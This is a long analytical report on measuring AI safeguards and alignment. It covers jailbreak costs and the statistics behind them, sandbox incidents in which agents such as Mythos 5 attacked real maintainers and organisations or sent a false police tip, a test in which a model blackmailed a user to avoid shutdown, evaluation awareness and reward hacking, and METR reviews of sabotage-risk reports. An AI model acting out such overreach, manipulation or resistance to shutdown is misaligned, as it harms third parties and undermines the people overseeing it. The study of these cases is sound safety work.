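FAR.AI put the gap between the strongest and weakest models at more than a hundredfold. With the same method on both sides, the gap is at least 87-fold for Grok 4.5 if the attacker screens and at least 15-fold if not. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is at least 36-fold with screening and at least 4-fold without. The researchers point out that the order of the models doesn't change, so the conclusion that some safeguards are much weaker than others looks solid. The size of the gap is uncertain in both directions, because $14,200 is a lower bound on a cost that could be far higher.

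The ranking of the domains is less stable. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. For the attacker who screens, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks costs $206, more than in the other three domains where it broke. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies of each other, which only the screening method discounts. According to the post, $58 was also enough for an attack that worked across every domain, which doesn't fit with the report, where no universal jailbreak is recorded for biology.

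The $14,200 floor is best read as a rough common bound, because Timm and colleagues give the same figure for both robust models and for biology on the weak ones, even though their formula includes each model's own price per query. They also write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much, but the formula gives an average, and an attacker facing that average would have about a 63% chance of succeeding for less. All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

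### What a null result can rule out

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol limit how common working attacks can be. If a randomly assembled attack has probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, 1,000 of them will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A tester who sees no success in 1,000 random attacks can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks work. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of attempts.

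| Random attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of finding at least one success if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If one in 10,000 random attacks works, a test with 1,000 attempts will find no working attack nine times out of ten, while an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will probably find one. In FAR.AI's case, the random sample alone can't rule out that 0.3% of the more than 100 million combinations work, which would be at least 300,000 attacks, though there may be none.

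The limit also applies only to attacks chosen the same way, at random from the same 67 building blocks, so it doesn't cover new techniques. The rule of three would give 0.6% for the 500 expert-guided attacks, but one person chose those rather than sampling them at random, so it is hard to say what the 0.6% would be a percentage of. The method of selection made a large difference for Grok 4.5, where the success rate was 12 times as high when the expert chose the attacks.

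Errors in scoring can weaken a null result further. FAR.AI used three automated judges and counted an attack as successful on a request only if it met all three judges' criteria. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, they missed a third of real successes. If they had missed successes evenly, a biological attack that worked every time would have scored about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been that even, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached that threshold in biology. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks.

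This is less of a worry for the two robust models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The team hand-checked 200 random answers from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no real successes, so the judges had missed none in that sample. FAR.AI also screened attacks on the two robust models at a medium reasoning setting, which should have made them somewhat easier to break than at the high setting.

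*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a sensible method for recording failures. It counts how many strategies an attacker tries before the first success, and treats a run without one as cut off at its limit, much as a medical trial treats patients who are still alive when it ends. A result of "no break" is almost impossible to interpret without that limit, and stating it, as in "no break within 20 strategies", lets someone later extend the test to 40.

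### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The two zeros therefore don't cover a kind of attack that a serious adversary would be likely to use.

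A June 2026 experiment did use adaptive attacks on one of those models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reports automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests. Under the strongest adaptive search, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 11.5% of the requests and Claude Fable 5 to 6.1%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on either model.

Both results can be correct because the June experimenters counted a request as broken if their search eventually got one harmful answer to it, while FAR.AI required a single technique that worked on three quarters of a domain. The June results refute the claim that Claude Fable 5 never gives harmful answers, but not the claim that it has no easy, reusable jailbreak. However, AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that a cybersecurity jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the model that month. The experimenters conclude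 that even the best models are "reliably breakable", which seems too strong for a search that failed on about 94% of requests. But that failure rate might not much hinder an attacker who needs only one answer and can reword the question.

The number of attempts affects attack results just as it affects capability scores. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. One tester could therefore report 1% and another 60% for equally effective attacks. The judge's mistakes also add up, so a judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers has about an even chance of flagging at least one of 30. The June experimenters guarded against this by having three other models vote on every apparent success.

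Cisco's study, by Conley and Chang, shows that letting attackers hold a conversation can change which models look safest. The researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and made 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could respond to refusals. The table gives attack success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
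| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Single-prompt tests can miss differences between models that appear in conversations. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast were equally easy to break with single prompts, but in conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of successful attacks among the 15 models and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest.

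The number of messages may not be the only reason the rates changed, because the single prompts and the conversations seem to have covered somewhat different subjects. The conversation figures are rates per attack. An average conversation contained nearly five attacks, so the chance that a whole conversation produces at least one success could be much higher. The subjects include both profanity and murder, so an overall rate is a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

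Conley and Chang tested the models without the extra filters that companies often add to finished products. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much they reduce it, so a company that wants to know how safe its own product is has to attack the finished product.

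### Measuring effort

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. If determined experts can eventually break every system, testers may learn more from measuring how long it takes than from asking whether anyone can do it.

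In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The institute called this a 40-fold increase. It also warned that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

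This is good evidence that better safeguards can make an attack take much more work, but it isn't evidence of a general trend, since it comes from two systems in one of the best-defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports similar contrasts within a single period. Biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes, and models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found almost no relationship between models' ability, as measured by a science test, and their resistance to attack. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

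The hours an expert needs to break a system are easier to interpret than a success rate, but they depend on the expert. Someone who has already broken three similar systems will be faster on the fourth, and an attack that took seven hours to invent may take a few minutes to copy. A developer who relies on the seven-hour figure therefore also relies on the attack staying secret, or on noticing and blocking it quickly.

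In the newest public results, from Gray Swan's November contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% per attempt, and the easiest was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, successes will cluster among the more skilled attackers, so most people's chances are lower and a few people's are much higher.

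Gray Swan also runs its own jailbreak tests on new models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguard.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Biology was slightly weaker than chemistry on all three, whereas FAR.AI and the UK institute had found it unusually well defended. The models and attacks were different, so this may not be a real change, but it is a reason not to assume that biological safeguards are always the strongest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which the single-attempt rates don't measure.

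Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. It also does private testing for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia doesn't seem to have received much leniency, given where its model finished in the contest.

Many jailbreaks never become public. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describes non-disclosure agreements that keep researchers from publishing vulnerabilities, and companies that dispute how serious the findings are. Trying to get harmful answers can itself violate a developer's usage policy, and legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. Some capable people presumably never try, and some who find a jailbreak can't disclose it. The absence of published attacks on a model is therefore much weaker evidence than a null result from testers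 who state what they tried and for how long.

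## Sandbox testing: measuring behaviour in isolation

In a sandbox test, testers fix the tasks beforehand, run the model on them in an isolated environment and count the outcomes. In an exploit run, by contrast, they keep changing their approach until something breaks or they run out of time. A sandbox test usually produces a rate, such as the share of hacking challenges that a model completes or the share of runs in which it oversteps its instructions. Every model gets the same tasks, so testers can compare rates across models. A "regulatory sandbox" is instead a legal arrangement in which an authority lets companies try out new products under its supervision.

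### Building a test

Britain's AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are controlled networks that mimic real systems (Shivam, 2026, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). The model acts as an agent, using software tools to work through many steps by itself towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. It runs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep it away from the institute's other systems.

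Testers can also simulate the whole environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's version of Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic in which a second model simulates the outside world. When the tested model issues a command, the second model writes a plausible response, and no computer runs the command. This is much safer and lets testers try many scenarios, but an invented response may contain mistakes that no real computer would make.

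The tasks depend on the claim. For hacking ability, the AI Security Institute groups capture-the-flag puzzles by difficulty and reports each model's average success rate at each level. It uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can also carry out a long attack with many steps.

Software can check whether a model found the hidden text in a puzzle, but it can't always tell whether the model cheated. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so someone has to review the model's actions as well as its score. Harm is even harder to score. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, a participant who worked on mental health recalled that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field. He held many training sessions and group discussions to get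 his expert annotators to agree.

Testers also have to run each task more than once. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved one of the institute's two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the second success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the test proves that the model can complete the range but gives only a rough estimate of how reliably.

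A high success rate on single tries can also hide unreliability. If a model stays within its instructions in 97% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has about an 86% chance of doing so five times in a row and about a 22% chance of doing so 50 times in a row. Evaluators should look at a model's best attempts to learn whether it *can* do something dangerous, but to test a claim that it always respects some limit, they should measure how consistently it does so.

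### What success and failure prove

One genuine success shows that a capability exists. Mythos Preview's three successes on the harder range therefore showed that it could complete the range, even though it also failed seven times.

A failure proves much less than a success, because the model may have failed for reasons largely unrelated to its ability, such as lacking a tool, misreading the instructions, refusing the task or running out of time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability. The institute found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable agents appear, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and even how fast the field seems to be advancing.

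To claim that a model lacks a capability, a developer also needs an upper bound on its performance. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks, and the developer considers 50% dangerous. The developer has to argue that better tools, more computing power and more skilled testers would add less than 30 percentage points. That argument needs evidence, such as scores that levelled off as testers gave the model more computing power. Without such evidence, the developer knows only that the model solved 20% of the tasks with these testers and this setup.

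Lower-bound reasoning fails if the successes aren't genuine. For example, reward hacking inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4. The reasoning also applies less well to tests of what a model tends to do. A model that misbehaves in 10% of sandbox runs could misbehave more or less often in real use, depending on how it responds to the artificial setting.

### Replication by other testers

A second team can check a result by rerunning the test, which can expose a crashed tool or a grading error. Testing the same claim in a different way can also expose faults in the original test's design.

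In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's models. Both companies relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. Each team used the other's models through an API, so neither tested finished products such as Claude Code. Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but left out o3-pro, one of OpenAI's strongest models, because its testing tools didn't work well with that model.

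A second team that knows less about a model may not get it to perform as well, so its lower score doesn't refute the first team's higher one. A higher score from the second team matters more. If both teams scored the tasks in the same way and the successes were genuine, the higher score is the better lower bound on what the model can do, whichever team got it. This is why METR's higher RE-Bench score for an older Claude model is important.

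Replication provides weak evidence when both teams use the same faulty environment. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026), Claude models attacked real organisations in four evaluations. One company, Irregular, had built all four, and each environment had an unintended internet connection. Anyone who reran those tests in the same environment would presumably have had the same connection and might not have noticed it either.

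### From the sandbox to the world

Critics have long doubted that a model's behaviour in an invented scenario predicts what it would do elsewhere. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK institute on tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. The institute complained that many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the man's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's milder options one by one. The result shows that the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but it provides almost no evidence of how often it would.

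An incident in July 2026 let the institute compare simulations with real events. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models. According to Shivam, agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 of those runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

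The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, so the agents had not broken out of anything. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. According to Cyber Daily, the institute also said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed an instruction not to manipulate people. These mistakes partly explain what happened, but people also give agents impossible tasks and incomplete instructions in ordinary work, so the behaviour isn't just a product of a bad test.

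### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In its reasoning, the model had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken them for characters, clear information that they were real should have stopped it.

On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was live. The model then resumed its task from the edited summary, in a simulator with no internet access. The researchers did this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added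 statements to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

The added facts changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. With about four of them in the summary, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. The institute rightly finds those three worrying, but the other 22 suggest that an explicit prohibition influenced the model far more than its own assessment that the attack would be harmful.

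*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two sets of replays differ in design, so their rates need not match, but both confirm that the original attack was not a one-off and that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to it.

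In the institute's replays, five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) also frequently attacked when they would say, if asked, that a real person would be harmed. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

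Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it carry on. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. For instance, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant in his project, although such files are common among human programmers. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that he was simulated.

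That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit a model that had learned to assume that hacking exercises are staged. Testers could separate the two explanations by trying cases in which believing that a person is simulated makes the task harder. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about causes is indirect, partly because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

### One hundred new scenarios

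The replays all started from one incident, so the institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an in-scope target and outsiders who were off limits. It ran each challenge two to five times per model and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping, in the model's reasoning |
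|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
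| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate fell in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 and rose with each newer OpenAI model.

Neither model attacked, but mostly for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the way were easier or if it were more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged in its reasoning that the attack was wrong or outside the task. For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the true attack rate in scenarios like these. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because the 300 runs repeated 100 scenarios and so weren't all independent.

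Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low. Its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the test ended.

### Does the model recognise the test?

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, which can distort results in either direction. If it takes its victims to be simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in real life. If it recognises that testers are checking its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend, it may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured "simulation awareness" and "evaluation awareness" separately. The table lists some of their measurements alongside others from 2026.

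| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| The institute read Mythos 5's reasoning in the 100 scenarios for any suspicion of an alignment test | 2% of runs |
| The institute asked Mythos 5 after such runs what the test was for | 45% of answers mentioned alignment |
| The institute looked for statements that the results of the model's commands were fabricated | GPT-6 Astra 89%, GPT-5.6 Sol 24%, the others under 10% |
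| OpenAI looked for statements about being in a simulation in records of its staff's real use | 0.76% |
| Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.6 about a real outside machine that it had attacked | 79% of answers called it a target built for the exercise, 21% a real machine that was part of the exercise |

The two figures for Mythos 5 show how much the result depends on the method. Reading the reasoning misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and asking the model afterwards may prompt a guess that played no part in its behaviour. The true share of runs in which suspicion affected Mythos 5's behaviour could lie between the two figures or outside them.

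Anthropic's newer models did better in the 100 scenarios, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. The institute says it can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Opus 5.5's perfect record is therefore good evidence of how it behaves when it suspects an alignment test, but weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

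The institute recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that the setting is simulated. The July incident strongly supports this, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people. Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake, and SC Media reports that when Anthropic questioned the model, it never identified the machine's owner as an unrelated third party. A developer can't dismiss an attack in a sandbox because the model thought the target was simulated, since models have reasoned the same way while attacking real targets.

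GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because the model correctly stated in most runs that the results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. The attacks were still outside its assigned task, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, so a customer who needs an agent to stay within its instructions has reason to worry either way.

Agents can also learn a lot from the sandbox. In April 2026 the institute reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model with that much information could easily work out that it was being tested.

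### Realism against containment

Testers could make a sandbox more realistic by connecting it to the real internet. The institute did this in July so that agents could find their own tools, as an attacker would. But a test of dangerous behaviour can then do damage outside the sandbox.

Telling a model that it is offline doesn't contain it. In the evaluations that led to the four attacks on real organisations, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the test gave it no way to. It then looked for other ways to finish and attacked the outside machine. A working exit would probably have prevented that attack, and would have made the test a better measure of whether the model stops when it should.

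Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent transcripts from its internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox, but it did find configuration errors that models had used.

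In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal tests, including sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete some calculations. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Claude models also accessed public data that normally costs money. Anthropic described most of these cases as persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given. The company believes the real-world impact was minimal.

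In the most troubling case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". The exercise wasn't designed as a dangerous test, which may be why nobody was watching it closely.

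Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar accidents, as long as the settings work this time. It also means the company has to test web-browsing agents on copies of websites. A copy may lack the errors, delays and oddities of the real site, and a model may detect the difference.

The institute has chosen a less drastic approach for future tests, with real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). It has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier incidents. Because such controls can fail, testers need to know whether a model could defeat them. In March 2026 the institute introduced SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well agents can break out of a sandbox.

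Replays like those of Järviniemi and colleagues keep the details of a real incident without the live connection, but they work only while the simulation is believable to the model. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

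## External peer review: outside experts judge the argument

A careful desk reviewer often finds that an argument depends on something the developer hasn't published. In external peer review, the developer can show the missing material to a few outside experts and let them publish their judgement, even if it is unfavourable. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and share their conclusions.

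The fullest public examples are METR's reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR published three between October 2025 and May 2026, and two more in autumn 2026.

### What reviewers can learn by asking

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions, such as hiding flaws in code or secretly spoiling safety research, that a model takes by itself and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

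According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. They also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions they expected their judgement to depend on. They then followed up in writing and in calls with staff, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

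The questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the model's chain of thought harder to monitor. Nobody could have found these miscommunications by reading the finished report. The exchange also changed the review. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, a few of them new.

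METR's second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and marked the objections that METR had dropped or downgraded because of private correspondence. One objection concerned an automated scan of the model's training tasks for any that reward seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that a basic human check had found those no more worrying than the rest. Based on this and other information, METR downgraded the objection from significant to minor.

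A developer's answer can also raise new doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

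Reviewers can also judge whether the developer's redactions hide anything important. In the pilot report, METR found only two redacted matters that affected its judgement: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It agreed that Anthropic should withhold the details, but recommended summarising them. The public therefore knows that an outsider has seen the undisclosed estimate and considered it relevant.

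### Judging a case, building one and refereeing a paper

In its first three reviews, METR judged arguments that Anthropic had constructed, so it started from Anthropic's list of dangers. The pilot report covered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The Opus 4.6 report covered eight, because Anthropic had dropped leaks that sabotage the company itself. Both times, METR accepted that a low risk from every item would mean a low risk overall. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping the ninth, but a reviewer who works through someone else's list is less likely to notice what is missing from it.

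Outside experts can instead build their own case by choosing the questions, collecting evidence and reaching a conclusion. METR did this between August and October 2026, when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks interviewing employees and analysing internal data that Anthropic provided. In November it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such an investigation takes far more time and access than commenting on a finished report, but the result depends less on what the developer thought to include.

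In journal peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, often anonymous, who advise on whether to publish it. They can check whether the method suits the question, whether the statistics are sound and whether the researchers have overlooked earlier work. Referees in any field seldom repeat the experiments, and with a proprietary model they often couldn't. The researchers may have had access to a version without safeguards, which the referees can't get, or the company may have changed or withdrawn the model since. Referees can ask for the raw data, but they have no right to question the company's staff or read its internal reviews.

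Journal review is most useful for methods that outlast a particular model, such as a way of scoring jailbreaks. It is less useful for deciding whether a new model is safe to release, because it can take months and referees judge the paper rather than the release decision. Companies also usually publish system cards and risk reports without sending them to a journal.

### METR's first three reviews

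| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of review | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic's claim | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low |
| Non-public access | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, checklist answers, staff interviews | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Additional material, plus some from the March review |
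| Main objection | The model might reason towards bad goals without writing it down | The model may have recognised the tests, and little evidence limits what it can do | The main evidence was a small staff survey |
| Did the report support the claim? | Yes, though some steps were overconfident | Partly | No |
| Was the claim true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows condense METR's judgements, and its reasons matter more than the one-word answers.

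In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to reason about simple matters, such as whether it is in a test, so Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't reveal. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models. It also rejected one of Anthropic's smaller arguments, that the model's weakness against jailbreaks was a sign of limited ability, because a model that is easy to trick might still be good at carrying out complex plans.

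The Opus 4.6 report claimed that Anthropic's alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and METR agreed. The report also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, but METR rated this claim "Uncertain". If the model could hide its goals, the assessment would have found nothing whether or not they existed. METR's agreement with the first claim is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no such goals, unless the second claim also holds.

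Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was too limited at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while safeguards and monitoring were in place. METR agreed with this too, but objected to the evidence. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't think would reliably reveal dangerous new abilities.

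METR fully agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded in the pilot report, but with only 9 of 15 in the Opus 4.6 report. It found problems with the reasoning behind 3 claims in the first and 8 in the second. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had revised the pilot report in response to METR's comments before METR gave its final grades. For Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the original and revised versions separately, and told readers to use the review of the original. This seems the better practice, because if a developer fixes every flaw the reviewer finds before anyone else sees the report, readers get a better document but can't tell how good the developer's own reasoning was.

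By the third review, the main problem had become Anthropic's survey of employees about how they used the model. Anthropic had used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to assess whether its models could automate research and development in important fields. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. In summarising the results, Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey.

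METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed anyway because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

### A true conclusion and a supported one

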